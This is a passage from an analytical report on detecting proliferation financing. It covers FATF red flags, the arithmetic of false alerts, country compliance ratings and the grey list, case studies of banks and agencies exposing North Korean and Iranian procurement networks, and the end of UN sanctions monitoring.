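Intermediaries split the purchase into pieces. A procurement network may use front companies and freight firms, route goods through several countries, and buy components from different suppliers so that no single order reveals the purpose. Each bank then sees what looks like a normal sale between two firms.

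A bank's check on who controls a customer fails when the real owner is hidden. The owner named on the papers may be a relative or associate of the real one, with several layers of companies between them. The FATF reports suspicions that North Korean bankers manage debit cards that Chinese banks issued to hundreds of local account holders. These account holders would look like ordinary domestic customers to the issuing banks.

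A network can use virtual assets to move value most of the way without banks. A broker may convert stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money and send it to a front company, whose bank sees only a transfer from the broker. Unlike most bank records, many cryptocurrency transactions are public, and investigators can trace them if they can connect a digital wallet to a person. But crypto firms in many countries do not check their customers well. By April 2024, three-quarters of the countries assessed by the FATF and its sister bodies were non-compliant or only partially compliant with the FATF's standard for such firms.

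The fourth method exploits shipping. Crews may disguise a ship's identity, switch off its tracking signal or transfer cargo at sea, none of which appears in a payment. A network may also redirect the goods by changing the transport documents after the ship has left. Even a bank that checks the documents for a letter of credit can miss this, because they may have been accurate when the ship sailed.

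### Which red flags can a bank check?

The same report lists 78 risk indicators, or red flags, which suggest that a transaction may be illicit but do not prove it. The FATF groups them by subject, with 25 about customers, 22 about transactions and 31 about trade. How useful they are to a bank depends largely on where the relevant information is held.

A bank can check for some warning signs in its own records. It can see that a customer logs in from a country other than the one they claim to be in, pays for a company's purchases from a personal account, changes the route of a payment at the last minute, or sends abroad almost exactly the amount of a recent cash deposit. A supplier's bank can see one company stop paying the supplier and another take over, which may mean that the network behind them has replaced a front company.

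A bank needs trade documents to spot other red flags, such as an invoice that does not name the end user, a freight company listed as the final recipient, or a weight or value that differs between the invoice and the transport documents. The bank will have these documents if it issued a letter of credit or lent against the invoice. Otherwise it has to ask the customer for them, and it needs some reason to ask.

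A third group of indicators depends on facts that hardly any bank has. For example, a buyer may change the shipping instructions without telling the exporter once the goods reach the freight company, or many small shipments may arrive at a warehouse and leave as one. The FATF acknowledges that some of its indicators require data from outside the bank, and that companies may need help from the authorities to use them.

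Even among the red flags that a bank can check, some narrow the search much more than others. One red flag is "the use of numerous bank accounts". Another is that the company works in shipping, import and export, textiles, garments, fishing or seafood, which in a port city could describe a large share of a bank's business customers. The FATF therefore says that one indicator alone may not justify suspicion. A combination is more informative, but only if the indicators don't tend to occur together in honest companies. An honest new import-export firm, for instance, is likely to have little online presence and to make payments unlike its earlier ones.

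### Why nearly all alerts can be wrong

The rarity of illicit payments makes all of this much harder. The following numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones. (The FATF says there is no agreed estimate even of the total funds that support proliferation.)

Suppose that banks handle 10 million payments in a year, of which 10 are illicit. If a monitoring system catches 90 per cent of the illicit payments and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lawful ones, the banks will have to find 9 correct alerts among about 100,000 false ones.

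The general formula is

share of alerts that are right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of payments that are illicit, known as the base rate, c is the share of illicit payments that the system catches, and f is the share of lawful payments that it wrongly flags. In the example, p is 0.000001, c is 0.9 and f is 0.01. The result is about 0.00009, so only about one alert in 11,000 is right.

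If each alert takes an analyst half an hour, the banks need 50,000 hours to review them all, or about 28 analysts working full time for a year. The analysts would also have to recognise an illicit payment after thousands of false alarms in a row.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more of the illicit payments. A system that caught all 10 would add only one correct alert, whereas if it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of lawful payments, about one alert in 1,100 would be right. For half of the alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 9 of the 10 million payments. Monitoring software seems very unlikely to achieve this with names, amounts and a line of free text.

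The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic. Illicit payments tend to come in groups, so an analyst who finds one may quickly find the rest of the network's payments at that bank. An alert that is wrong about weapons may also expose tax fraud or money laundering, since many of the same red flags apply. But neither point reduces the number of alerts. A bank could save money by making its monitoring less sensitive, at the risk of losing some of the 9 correct alerts too.

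### What improves the odds

The most direct remedy is to search where illicit payments are more common. Suppose a financial intelligence unit gives the banks the names of 20 suspicious companies, which made 2,000 of the 10 million payments, including 5 of the illicit ones. One in 400 of these payments is illicit, compared with one in a million overall. The same monitoring system would produce, on average, between four and five correct alerts and about 20 false ones, so nearly one in five alerts would be correct. Analysts could even review all 2,000 payments by hand.

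France's financial intelligence unit, Tracfin, has used such named leads. It issued a "call for vigilance" about a man and companies he owned, and banks responded with suspicious activity reports. The notice also pointed to his wife, who had become manager of one of the companies less than a month before the United States sanctioned him. The FATF says these reports helped detect a purchase of American electronics for a Russian company.

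Governments often get the names for these leads from intelligence that they cannot pass to a bank, sometimes because a foreign partner has restricted its use. Leads also would not help banks to find companies that the authorities do not know about, and in the example half of the illicit payments came from such companies.

Banks and authorities need more evidence about each payment to find unknown companies. Suppose they ran a second test on the roughly 100,000 flagged payments, and that it was as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first test's. It would keep about 8 of the illicit payments and only 1,000 of the lawful ones. A third such test would leave about 7 illicit payments and 10 lawful ones, so about 42 per cent of the remaining alerts would be correct. Each test multiplies the odds that a flagged payment is illicit by c ÷ f, which is 90 here. However, the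 three tests together would miss about three of the 10 illicit payments, while the first test alone would miss one.

Sharing data between banks could provide some of this evidence. In the example of the precision parts, one bank may see the trading company pay the manufacturer while another sees money arrive from the hidden buyer. They could see the whole deal only by combining their records. Since April 2024, six large banks in Singapore have been able to share customer information in a similar way through COSMIC, a platform run by the country's central bank that has proliferation financing as one of its three priorities. They may share information on a customer who shows several red flags, once the case passes set thresholds. In the United Kingdom, banks and police exchange intelligence through the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, which has a group on sanctions evasion. The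 FATF presents both programs as good examples but gives no figures on what either has found.

Privacy law is the obstacle to sharing information that companies mention most. In the FATF's consultation, 41 per cent of respondents named data protection and privacy as a challenge, and 29 per cent named confidentiality and secrecy rules. Sharing is most useful when the banks know different things about a customer. If two banks flag the same honest company because it is new, trades with many countries and has an unclear ownership structure, the second alert repeats the first bank's mistake and adds almost nothing.

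Customs records are more likely to add new information because they describe the goods. An export declaration typically lists a product code, weight, value, destination and consignee. Officials who match it with the payment may find that a company in one country is paying for the machine parts to be sent to another, and that the consignee has never imported any before. The FATF says that investigations are more effective when authorities combine financial, customs and intelligence data, but it does not measure by how much.

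Banks generally cannot see other companies' customs declarations, so a government office would have to match payments to declarations. This is not easy, because one payment may cover several shipments, a deposit may arrive months before the goods leave, and the company that pays may not be the one on the declaration. A smuggler can also lie to customs about what a shipment contains, although the false description has to be consistent with a weight and value that officials can check.

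## How does the FATF get countries to comply, and do they?

Banks carry out these checks because governments require them to, but the FATF cannot force governments to impose that requirement. It has no treaty behind it and cannot fine a country that ignores its Recommendations. It relies on political promises, inspections by officials from other countries, and public lists of countries with weak controls. By April 2025, just over half of the countries assessed had adequate laws on proliferation sanctions, but only about one in six applied them well.

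### A political promise instead of a treaty

The FATF's 40 members are 38 countries or territories and two regional organisations (the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council). Most other countries belong to one of nine regional sister bodies, such as MONEYVAL in Europe. All 205 jurisdictions in this network have committed themselves "at the highest political level" to the Recommendations, according to the FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, but no court can enforce that commitment.

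The regional bodies evaluate their own members, but they use the FATF's standards and largely its methods. For example, after the FATF changed its evaluation procedures in 2022, the body for eastern and southern Africa had to rewrite its own to match (ESAAMLG, 2025).

For proliferation sanctions, a country's promise to the FATF mostly repeats an existing duty, because UN members must apply the Security Council's asset freezes with or without that promise. The Council does not routinely inspect each country's laws and banks, so the FATF's main contribution is to check whether countries comply.

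### One evaluation from start to finish

The FATF checks compliance through mutual evaluations, which are peer reviews of a country's laws and their results. The assessors are mostly officials from other governments. The team that visited Canada in November 2025 included supervision and sanctions experts from Sri Lanka, Italy, Hong Kong, Japan, Ireland, Australia and the United Kingdom, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial crime auditors visit Canada after record bank fine*.

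Singapore went through the process in 2025 and 2026. The assessors began by studying the country's risks and choosing what to focus on. They also compared its laws with the Recommendations where either had changed since the last review, and kept the old ratings for everything else. Singapore then had to show what its laws had achieved, with evidence such as statistics and case files.

The on-site visit to Singapore ended on 18 July 2025. During such visits, assessors question ministries, supervisors, police and private firms. Under the FATF's procedures, they then write two drafts of the report, and reviewers check the result for quality and consistency with other evaluations. The FATF's members adopted the report at their February 2026 plenary, and the FATF published it on 6 May, nearly ten months after the visit.

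The report gives a country two kinds of ratings. Technical compliance ratings assess its laws against each Recommendation as compliant, largely compliant (minor shortcomings), partially compliant (moderate shortcomings) or non-compliant (major shortcomings). Effectiveness ratings assess its results against eleven goals, which the FATF calls immediate outcomes. Immediate Outcome 11 is that people and organisations involved in weapons proliferation are prevented, in line with the UN resolutions, from raising, moving or using funds.

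The FATF's ratings for effectiveness are high, substantial, moderate and low. A moderate rating means that the country achieves the goal only to some extent and needs major improvements. The FATF counts countries as effective only if they are rated high or substantial.

FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) rated the country largely compliant with Recommendation 7 but moderate on Immediate Outcome 11, down from substantial in 2016. Singapore bans all trade with North Korea, its banks and other firms had filed a very large number of suspicious transaction reports related to proliferation, and prosecutors had won cases against 22 people and eight companies for breaching North Korea sanctions or export controls. However, the penalties were fairly low. Singapore also had few measures aimed at its particular risks, even though its port, financial centre and crypto industry make it one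 of the places most vulnerable to proliferation financing.

The assessors were especially concerned about private offices in Singapore that represent foreign "flags of convenience", states that register ships owned by foreigners. Staff at these offices knew very little about their duties under the sanctions. According to Singapore Law Watch, some of the offices are inside embassies and may have diplomatic immunity, which would make them hard to supervise.

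Assessors judge results against each country's risks, so ratings are hard to compare between countries. A moderate rating in Singapore may reflect more enforcement than a substantial rating in a country that North Korean buyers rarely use.

After the evaluation, Singapore received a list of actions to complete within three years. One was to design measures for specific proliferation-financing risks, including the flag-state offices. FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) reports that the country went into regular follow-up, the lightest of three levels. Countries with worse ratings go into enhanced follow-up and must report more often. The worst cases go to a review group that can recommend putting the country on a public list.

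### The grey list and the black list

The FATF's longer list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", is usually called the grey list. A country on it has agreed to fix specific weaknesses by set deadlines. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June 2026, from Haiti and Yemen to Kuwait and Monaco. The black list consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to check business with Myanmar more strictly.

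A grey-listed country has to complete its action plan and then show visiting assessors that the reforms are working. In June 2026 the FATF decided that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco were ready for this visit. It removed all four on 30 October, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports. The four had spent between two and four years on the list, and 18 countries remained on it after they left.

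Other countries take longer. Haiti joined the grey list in June 2021 and Cameroon in June 2023, and both had missed all their deadlines by June 2026. In October the FATF warned Vietnam about slow reform, according to *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

Proliferation is only a small part of what grey-listed countries have to fix. The FATF (2026) wants Iraq to get better at identifying evasion of proliferation sanctions, and Laos to check whether its banks apply them. But none of the six reforms that Monaco completed was about proliferation, nor are any of the three that Kuwait still has to complete. A country can therefore leave the list without showing that it would catch a front company buying weapons parts.

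### Why countries want to get off the list

The grey list carries no formal penalty, and the FATF does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to customers from grey-listed countries. Governments still work hard to get off the list, mainly because banks react to it anyway.

When the FATF changes its list, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network tells American banks to take the FATF's view into account when they review their policies. A bank may then raise a listed country's risk score, so that customers from that country have to answer more questions and wait longer for payments. Some foreign banks may decide that accounts for that country's banks are no longer worth keeping. The European Union goes further and requires banks to apply stricter checks to countries on its own high-risk list, which largely follows the FATF's.

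Julia Morse, a political scientist, argues in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that banks create much of the pressure in this way. Morse compared how soon listed and unlisted countries criminalized terrorist financing to the FATF's standard. Listed countries did so sooner, and the difference was larger among countries more integrated into international finance. This fits the explanation, because a country that hardly uses foreign banks has little to fear from them.

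*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used SWIFT data on payments between countries and found that the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 10 per cent after the FATF grey-listed it, while the number it sent did not change. A weaker economy would probably have reduced outgoing payments too, so the result suggests that people or banks elsewhere had become more cautious.

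*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 to estimate that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. This is a very large effect for a list with no formal penalty. It may be an overestimate, because the FATF lists countries when their institutions are weak, and investors may be leaving for the same reason. The paper uses a machine-learning method to select which other influences on investment to control for, but statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of listing from the effect of weak institutions.

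The research is fairly convincing that listing makes countries pass laws, but it concerns money laundering and terrorist financing, and none of the studies tested whether listing made a country better at stopping weapons purchases. Listing also works poorly against the states the proliferation rules mainly target. North Korea already has so little access to foreign banks that the FATF can hardly reduce it further. Listing is more useful against third countries where a North Korean buyer might set up a trading company, because those countries have ordinary banking relationships to lose.

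### How many countries comply?

Countries have done much better at passing laws on proliferation sanctions than at applying them. These are the ratings as of April 2025, from the FATF's report on sanctions evasion:

| | Countries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant with Recommendation 7 | 26 of 194 | 13% |
| Largely compliant | 79 of 194 | 41% |
| Partially compliant or non-compliant | 89 of 194 | 46% |
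| High or substantial effectiveness, Immediate Outcome 11 | about 32 of 194 | 16% |
| – among FATF members | about 17 of 38 | 45% |
| – among members of regional bodies only | about 15 of 156 | 10% |

The first two rows add up to 105 countries with adequate laws. Even if every country with adequate results was among them, more than 70 had adequate laws but not adequate results.

The true gap may be somewhat smaller. A country that improves its law can get a better technical rating in a follow-up report, but its effectiveness rating normally stays the same until the next evaluation. Evaluation rounds used to last about ten years, so some of the poor ratings were long out of date. On the other hand, these evaluations mostly did not test the newer duty to assess proliferation-financing risks, which many countries have neglected.

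The weakness was already apparent in 2016, when Dall, Berger and Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reviewed efforts against proliferation financing. Their paper, *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, found that the subject got little attention compared with money laundering and terrorist financing, and that banks relied heavily on checking names against lists. The FATF has since added the duty to assess risk, but the ratings from 2025 suggest that many countries still give proliferation low priority.

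### First results from the new round

The FATF designed its current round of evaluations to give more weight to results. The cycle is six years instead of about ten, and countries get specific actions with deadlines. The table shows ratings for eight countries from this round. Seven are from the FATF's summary of 26 May (FATF 2026), and the eighth is from the FATF's *Canada*, which includes the evaluation published on 29 September 2026. The last column gives ratings for Immediate Outcome 5, which covers whether a country prevents the misuse of companies and its authorities can find out who owns them.

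| Country | Law on proliferation sanctions | Results on proliferation sanctions | Results on company ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Largely compliant | Moderate | High |
| Belgium | Largely compliant | Moderate | Moderate |
| Canada | Largely compliant | Substantial | Moderate |
| Italy | Largely compliant | Substantial | Moderate |
| Latvia | Largely compliant | High | High |
| Malaysia | Compliant | Substantial | Moderate |
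| Serbia | Largely compliant | Substantial | Substantial |
| Singapore | Largely compliant | Moderate | Moderate |

All eight countries have adequate laws, and five are effective. That share is far higher than the 16 per cent in the last round, but six of the eight are FATF members, and members did better in that round too. Half of those six are effective, compared with 45 per cent of members in the last round. There is no sign yet of a real improvement, though eight countries are too few to rule one out.

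Canada scored in the upper half of the scale for both its law and its results on proliferation sanctions, but it got moderate ratings for supervising banks and for prosecuting money laundering. The FATF's main public criticism was that Canada should do more to investigate and prosecute sophisticated money laundering, according to Reuters' *Canada should strengthen prosecution of sophisticated financial crime, global watchdog says* (2026).

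The last two columns of the table are hard to reconcile if a good rating for Immediate Outcome 11 means that a country can find hidden buyers, because finding them usually depends on knowing who controls a company. Canada, Italy and Malaysia all got substantial ratings for proliferation sanctions even though their results on company ownership needed major improvements. Austria had the opposite combination. The most likely explanation is that Immediate Outcome 11 gives a lot of weight to other things, such as how quickly a country passes on new UN listings and whether its banks understand their duties. These matter, but a country could do well on them and still miss most front companies.

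Malaysia and Singapore are also two of the five countries that the American chip rule of November 2026 singles out because of the risk of diversion. Their ratings are weak evidence about chip smuggling, since they concern only the UN's weapons sanctions. But the ratings do show that Singapore, one of the world's best-resourced financial centres, has trouble adapting its controls to the ways buyers might use it.

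### Is it mostly paperwork?

Critics of the FATF say it rewards countries for passing laws and setting up committees, whether or not these stop any crime. The gap between the two kinds of ratings supports this. For example, ACAMS (2025), an association for anti-money-laundering specialists, reports that Belgium is compliant or largely compliant with 33 of the 40 Recommendations but got a moderate rating for nine of the eleven outcomes. Belgium's rating for Immediate Outcome 11 was moderate in both 2015 and 2025.

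The FATF's defence is that it publishes the poor results itself and changed its method because of them. Its president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, said Belgium's new laws would "lay the ground for greater effectiveness" and that the country now had to put its policies into practice. Laws do have to come first, because a bank cannot freeze an account without legal authority, however good its monitoring is. But ten years is a long time to spend on this stage, and the list is an imprecise way to speed up progress. A government can more easily show assessors a new law than show that it prevented a procurement network from forming.

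### Who writes the rules?

The FATF's 38 member countries and territories set standards that 205 jurisdictions promise to follow. According to the membership list in FATF (2026), 18 of the 38 are in western Europe and only one, South Africa, is in Africa. None of the 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June 2026 was a member. To finance officials in Kenya or Nepal, the FATF can look like a club of mostly rich states that inspects everyone else.

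The FATF has a varied membership that includes China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, and regional bodies take part in its meetings. It has also grey-listed its own members, including Iceland in 2019, Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. In October 2024 it announced that it would focus its reviews for listing on its members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors. It would normally leave out the least developed countries unless they posed a significant risk.

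This change answers part of the criticism, because a weak bank supervisor in a major financial centre can do more damage than one in a very poor country. The change does not give poorer countries a vote on the standards. The difference between 45 and 10 per cent effectiveness may reflect how well the rules suit different countries as well as how hard those countries try. A government with a few dozen financial investigators has good reason to assign them to corruption cases instead of having them look for a North Korean buyer who may never appear.

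### Banks that avoid the risk by dropping customers

When a bank cannot tell which of its customers in a country are risky, it may close all their accounts. This makes commercial sense even for a small trading company that is almost certainly honest, because the bank may earn only a few thousand dollars a year from the company but could be fined many millions if it turned out to be a front.

The damage is hard to measure. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, counted about a fifth fewer active correspondent banks in 2018 than in 2011. Some banks left because the business was unprofitable, so the FATF's rules explain only part of the decline. Charities complain of similar treatment. CMPAC, a Canadian Muslim advocacy group, told the FATF's assessors that Canada's approach to terrorist financing had led to the financial exclusion of Muslim-led charities.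 This is only CMPAC's account, and it concerns terrorist-financing rules, but banks use much the same risk scores for proliferation financing.

The FATF replies that its standards "do not envisage derisking", the term for this practice. It asks countries to make sure reactions to the grey list do not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or the money migrants send home.

The reply is correct about the text of the standards but leaves out banks' incentives. A supervisor can punish a bank for missing a front company but seldom punishes one for turning away an honest importer. The FATF also benefits from the caution it criticises. Governments want to leave the grey list largely because foreign banks are wary of the countries on it. If banks did exactly what the FATF asks and treated customers from those countries no more strictly than before the listing, the list would lose much of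 its force.

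## Have banks caught weapons procurement networks?

A country's rating shows whether its laws and procedures look sound. Checking who first noticed the networks that authorities have exposed is a more direct test of the system. In the published cases, banks have sometimes been the first to notice someone raising money for North Korea or Iran, but hardly ever the first to notice a purchase of weapons parts. Their records have mostly helped after police, customs officers or another agency already had a suspect.

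### Seven cases

The table shows seven of the several dozen cases from governments in the FATF's 2025 report on sanctions evasion. The "first alarm" is whatever led the authorities to the network, as far as the FATF reports it.

| Case | Goods | Route of the money | First alarm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank | Fuel, metals, electronics and other goods | Over 250 front companies, with dollar payments through US banks | Not public | US charges against more than 30 people |
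| Inverters for an Iranian buyer | Inverters worth about $25,000 | Accounts of a front company in the United Arab Emirates | The nuclear regulator, while reviewing export permits | Goods seized, about $9,500 frozen |
| Canadian electronics exporter | Integrated circuits | Transfers from Russia and possible transit countries | Police | New investigation, indictments sought abroad |
| French component suppliers | US-made electronics | Many accounts of two French companies | News reports and a notice from the financial intelligence unit | €1 million frozen |
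| The coal ship *Petrel 8* | Coal | An Indonesian company's $4 million purchase of the ship | The UN list and a sea patrol | Ship sent for scrap |
| Equipment seller in Senegal | Cranes, lorries and other machines | Customers' cheques worth over €300,000 | A bank's checks on its customer | Assets frozen |
| Oil network in the Emirates | Oil | $70 million in sales, passed on to a suspected front company | A bank's report | Arrests, businesses suspended |

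In the last two cases, a bank raised the first alarm about a network that was earning money. In the cases where a network was buying parts, the first alarm came from a source other than a bank, or its source is not public.

### When a bank noticed first

The company in Senegal sold building machinery and other equipment. After the company cashed an unusual number of cheques, its bank looked at it more closely and found that its parent company was in Pyongyang and on the UN list. The bank filed a suspicious transaction report, which led to a freeze of the company's assets. This is how the controls are supposed to work, but the case was easy because the company's owner and manager were both North Korean nationals, and the bank could have asked about their nationality when it opened the account.

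A bank in the Emirates reported a transfer to an oil company suspected of supporting a weapons programme. Investigators traced the money back to two shipping companies that had used forged documents to sell oil to a terrorist group. The police arrested all the suspects, one of whom confessed to helping Iran evade sanctions.

The FATF describes two further cases in which a bank or other financial firm noticed first. In Nigeria, a financial institution reported unreasonably large transactions, totalling more than €616,000, that turned out to involve a diplomat's spouse and North Korea's state insurance company, which is on the UN list. In France, a North Korean diplomat bought a flat in Paris in 2015 and rented it out. The UN listed him in 2017, but the rent kept reaching him through intermediaries with accounts in several countries until a European bank raised the alarm in 2019. Banks had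 therefore failed for about two years to freeze ordinary rental income going to a man the UN had listed by name.

All four cases are about raising money. A plausible reason is that money a listed party earns has to end up with that party or someone close to it, so a bank has a chance of finding the connection. When the same party buys parts, the payment goes to a respectable manufacturer, and the only suspicious company is the one that pays.

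The nearest exception is a Canadian case. A foreign financial intelligence unit sent FINTRAC, its Canadian counterpart, details of 90 suspicious transfers worth about $2.5 million that banks had reported. Some of the transfers involved companies that another country had already sanctioned for buying dual-use goods for Russia's defence industry, and some of the Canadian parties had already been under investigation. The banks helped uncover more of a procurement network, but part of it was known before they reported the transfers.

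### When someone else noticed first

The case of the Canadian electronics exporter began in 2017, when police told FINTRAC they suspected the company of shipping controlled circuits. FINTRAC then looked at what banks had reported about the company. The banks had described money from shell companies in tax havens, transfers whose country of origin did not match the sender's address, and an account that the company kept emptying by writing cheques to its shareholders. They had also compared the pattern to known schemes for laundering Russian money. In one report, a bank noted that some transfers came from countries that may be transit points for dual-use goods or for other illicit business.

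The banks had noticed that something was wrong and raised dual-use goods as one possible explanation. But most of the signs they described also fit money laundering, and the reports, as the FATF summarises them, do not mention circuits. The specific suspicion about the goods came from the police, who learned new names from the banks' reports. According to the police, FINTRAC's information led to a new investigation and contributed to efforts to indict suspects in another country.

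The inverters were discovered because the front company applied to the Emirati nuclear regulator for export permits. A physical inspection later showed that the company was acting for a buyer in another country. Financial investigators froze three accounts afterwards. The regulator would have had no papers to examine if the company had shipped the goods without applying.

In the French case, Tracfin notified banks after the United States had sanctioned the owner of the two companies, so the banks were looking for someone whose name was already public. Neither the owner nor his companies were on a French or EU sanctions list, so there was no obvious legal ground for a freeze. Tracfin and the banks relied on the suspicion that a sanctioned Russian company still controlled one of the two firms despite having sold its shares to a foreign investor. The banks still made a difference, because their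 regular contact with Tracfin kept the money from leaving during the investigation.

The *Petrel 8* had been on the UN sanctions list since 2017 for carrying coal in breach of the sanctions on North Korea. Indonesian authorities on patrol detained it in 2022, and the country's financial intelligence unit then traced its sale by a Japanese company to an Indonesian one. An Indonesian bank had financed the purchase. The FATF does not give the date of the sale. If it was after 2017, the ship was already on the list when the bank financed it, and the bank should have been able to discover this by checking the ship's permanent identification number. Investigators found no direct financial link to North Korea at first, so they might never have discovered the ship's past from the payments alone.

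In another case, US prosecutors charged four Chinese nationals in January 2024 with using front companies in China to buy American electronic components for Iranian military organisations. The alleged purchases began by May 2007 and continued until at least July 2020. The defendants allegedly told the American suppliers that the parts were for use in China. To the front companies' banks, the payments would have looked like ordinary purchases from American manufacturers. The FATF's account of the case mentions no bank report in those 13 years.

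The same is true of the Foreign Trade Bank case. According to the indictment, unsealed in May 2020, American intermediary banks processed the front companies' dollar payments. Some of those banks may have filed reports that the indictment does not mention.

These cases are not a random sample, because governments chose which ones to submit. Some told the FATF that they could not declassify the intelligence behind their best material, so cases that began with intelligence are probably underrepresented. A bank's success is easier to publish, and a government that wants banks to file more reports has a good reason to publish it. The selection of cases is therefore unlikely to fully explain why banks were the first to notice so few of the purchases.

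### Few investigations, fewer convictions

The FATF says that laws may have improved considerably since its previous study in 2010, but "examples of effective investigations and prosecutions remain scarce in 2025". It adds that many of the obstacles it listed in 2010 still exist.

Nearly a third of countries did not name suspicious activity reports as a way of detecting proliferation financing. According to the FATF, this is because many countries have not made proliferation financing a crime, so banks there may have no duty to report it. A bank may still report the customer for something else, but without the facts that would connect the customer to weapons. Nearly half of countries did not say they had a list of red flags for proliferation financing. About a quarter said their only contact with private firms on the subject was to receive their reports, which means the authorities there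 give banks no guidance on it.

A case can also fail after the authorities have found the network. Prosecutors in Taiwan investigated 11 suspected breaches of the North Korea sanctions between January 2017 and October 2022, most of them involving oil transferred between ships at sea. Five cases ended in convictions and three in acquittals, while the other three never reached court. The law required proof that the accused knew they were trading with a sanctioned party, which was hard to show when they had dealt through middlemen.

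Other governments told the FATF that they struggle to prove that goods reached a sanctioned country, or that a payment was connected to a weapons programme, when the evidence is spread across several countries. Some prosecutors bring charges of forgery or obstruction of justice instead. Australia first sentenced someone for breaching the North Korea sanctions in 2021, 15 years after the UN imposed them. The man, who had used front companies and offshore accounts to broker deals in coal, oil and missile technology, was sentenced to three and a half years.

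A low number of convictions does not prove that banks are failing, because a government may prefer to watch a network, or to stop a shipment quietly and protect its source, rather than prosecute. But when convictions are rare, banks seldom see a full account of how a procurement network paid for its goods, and they need such accounts to improve their monitoring.

### What North Korea still manages to do

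North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006, but it continues to develop nuclear weapons and missiles and still earns a great deal of money abroad. The best recent estimates come from *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments that tracks sanctions breaches. It estimates that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The ByBit theft, which the FATF puts at $1.5 billion and the MSMT at $1.4 billion, made up most of the second figure. The 2025 total had passed $2 billion by the end of the year, according to the US government statement in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

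MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that workers abroad brought in another $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Together, the two sources of income come to roughly $2.5 billion or more in one year, before laundering costs. By comparison, the sums authorities froze in the cases above were mostly below €1 million.

Banks could not have prevented the thefts, which are failures of computer security, but they matter later, when the thieves want ordinary money. The MSMT found that North Korea used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money from thefts or from its IT workers. It also found that North Korean officials used stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, in deals for military equipment and raw materials such as copper. If a supplier accepts stablecoins, the purchase may not pass through a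 bank.

North Korea also had more than 50 of its own bankers working abroad in mid-2024, although a Security Council resolution requires governments to expel them. Between 2023 and mid-2024, those in Russia and one neighbouring country handled transactions worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Some host governments know about this and do not object. The United States alleges that Russia's central bank organised a scheme in which a bank in South Ossetia, a Russian-occupied part of Georgia, secretly opened accounts for two listed North Korean banks. In another alleged scheme, in late 2023, a Russian state-linked bank helped set up a Moscow company to collect North Korean money that had been frozen in defunct Russian banks. The company received millions of dollars. The FATF standards rely on governments to supervise their banks, so they are almost useless where the government is helping the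 sanctions evaders.

### What was lost with the UN experts

Until 2024, a panel of experts investigated breaches of the North Korea sanctions for the Security Council. AP's *US and allies accuse North Korea and Russia* reports that the panel had published reports since 2010 and that Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024. One of the panel's last reports described its efforts to investigate North Korean munitions in Ukraine, so Russia had an obvious interest in ending the panel's work.

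The panel named companies, ships and people, and banks could use those names even if the Security Council had not listed them. In its last year, the panel covered, among other things, 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. In June 2024 the FATF's members said the end of the panel had made it harder to get reliable information about North Korea's proliferation financing.

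The MSMT took over some of this work. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its first report, in May 2025, the MSMT said that the veto had left the world without an effective international mechanism to monitor the sanctions. It uses information from its members and from public sources. Before publishing its 2026 report on workers, it notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond.

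The MSMT only partly replaces the panel. The panel worked for the Security Council and included experts from China and Russia, which made its findings harder to dismiss as Western accusations. Neither country belongs to the MSMT, yet most of the North Korean workers it is trying to count are in those two countries. It estimates the total number of workers abroad at between 35,600 and 101,280. The panel reported twice a year on many kinds of evasion. The first three MSMT reports each covered one subject (military cooperation with Russia, cybercrime and overseas labour), and none was mainly about how North Korea buys parts through front companies.

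The lapse in UN monitoring may have helped North Korea's coal trade recover. *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports claims by a human rights group in Seoul and the British research group Data Desk that North Korea's banned coal and mineral exports have recovered without UN oversight. The timing fits, but Russia also grew much closer to North Korea in the same period, and that could have revived the trade even if UN monitoring had continued.

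The UN list has barely changed in the meantime. Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026) reports a change on 13 November 2026, but it only amended an existing entry. New names now come from individual governments. In late October 2026 the MSMT's 11 members and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions over North Korean hackers and workers, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). These national listings do not bind banks in countries that follow only the UN list.

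### Iran in 2026

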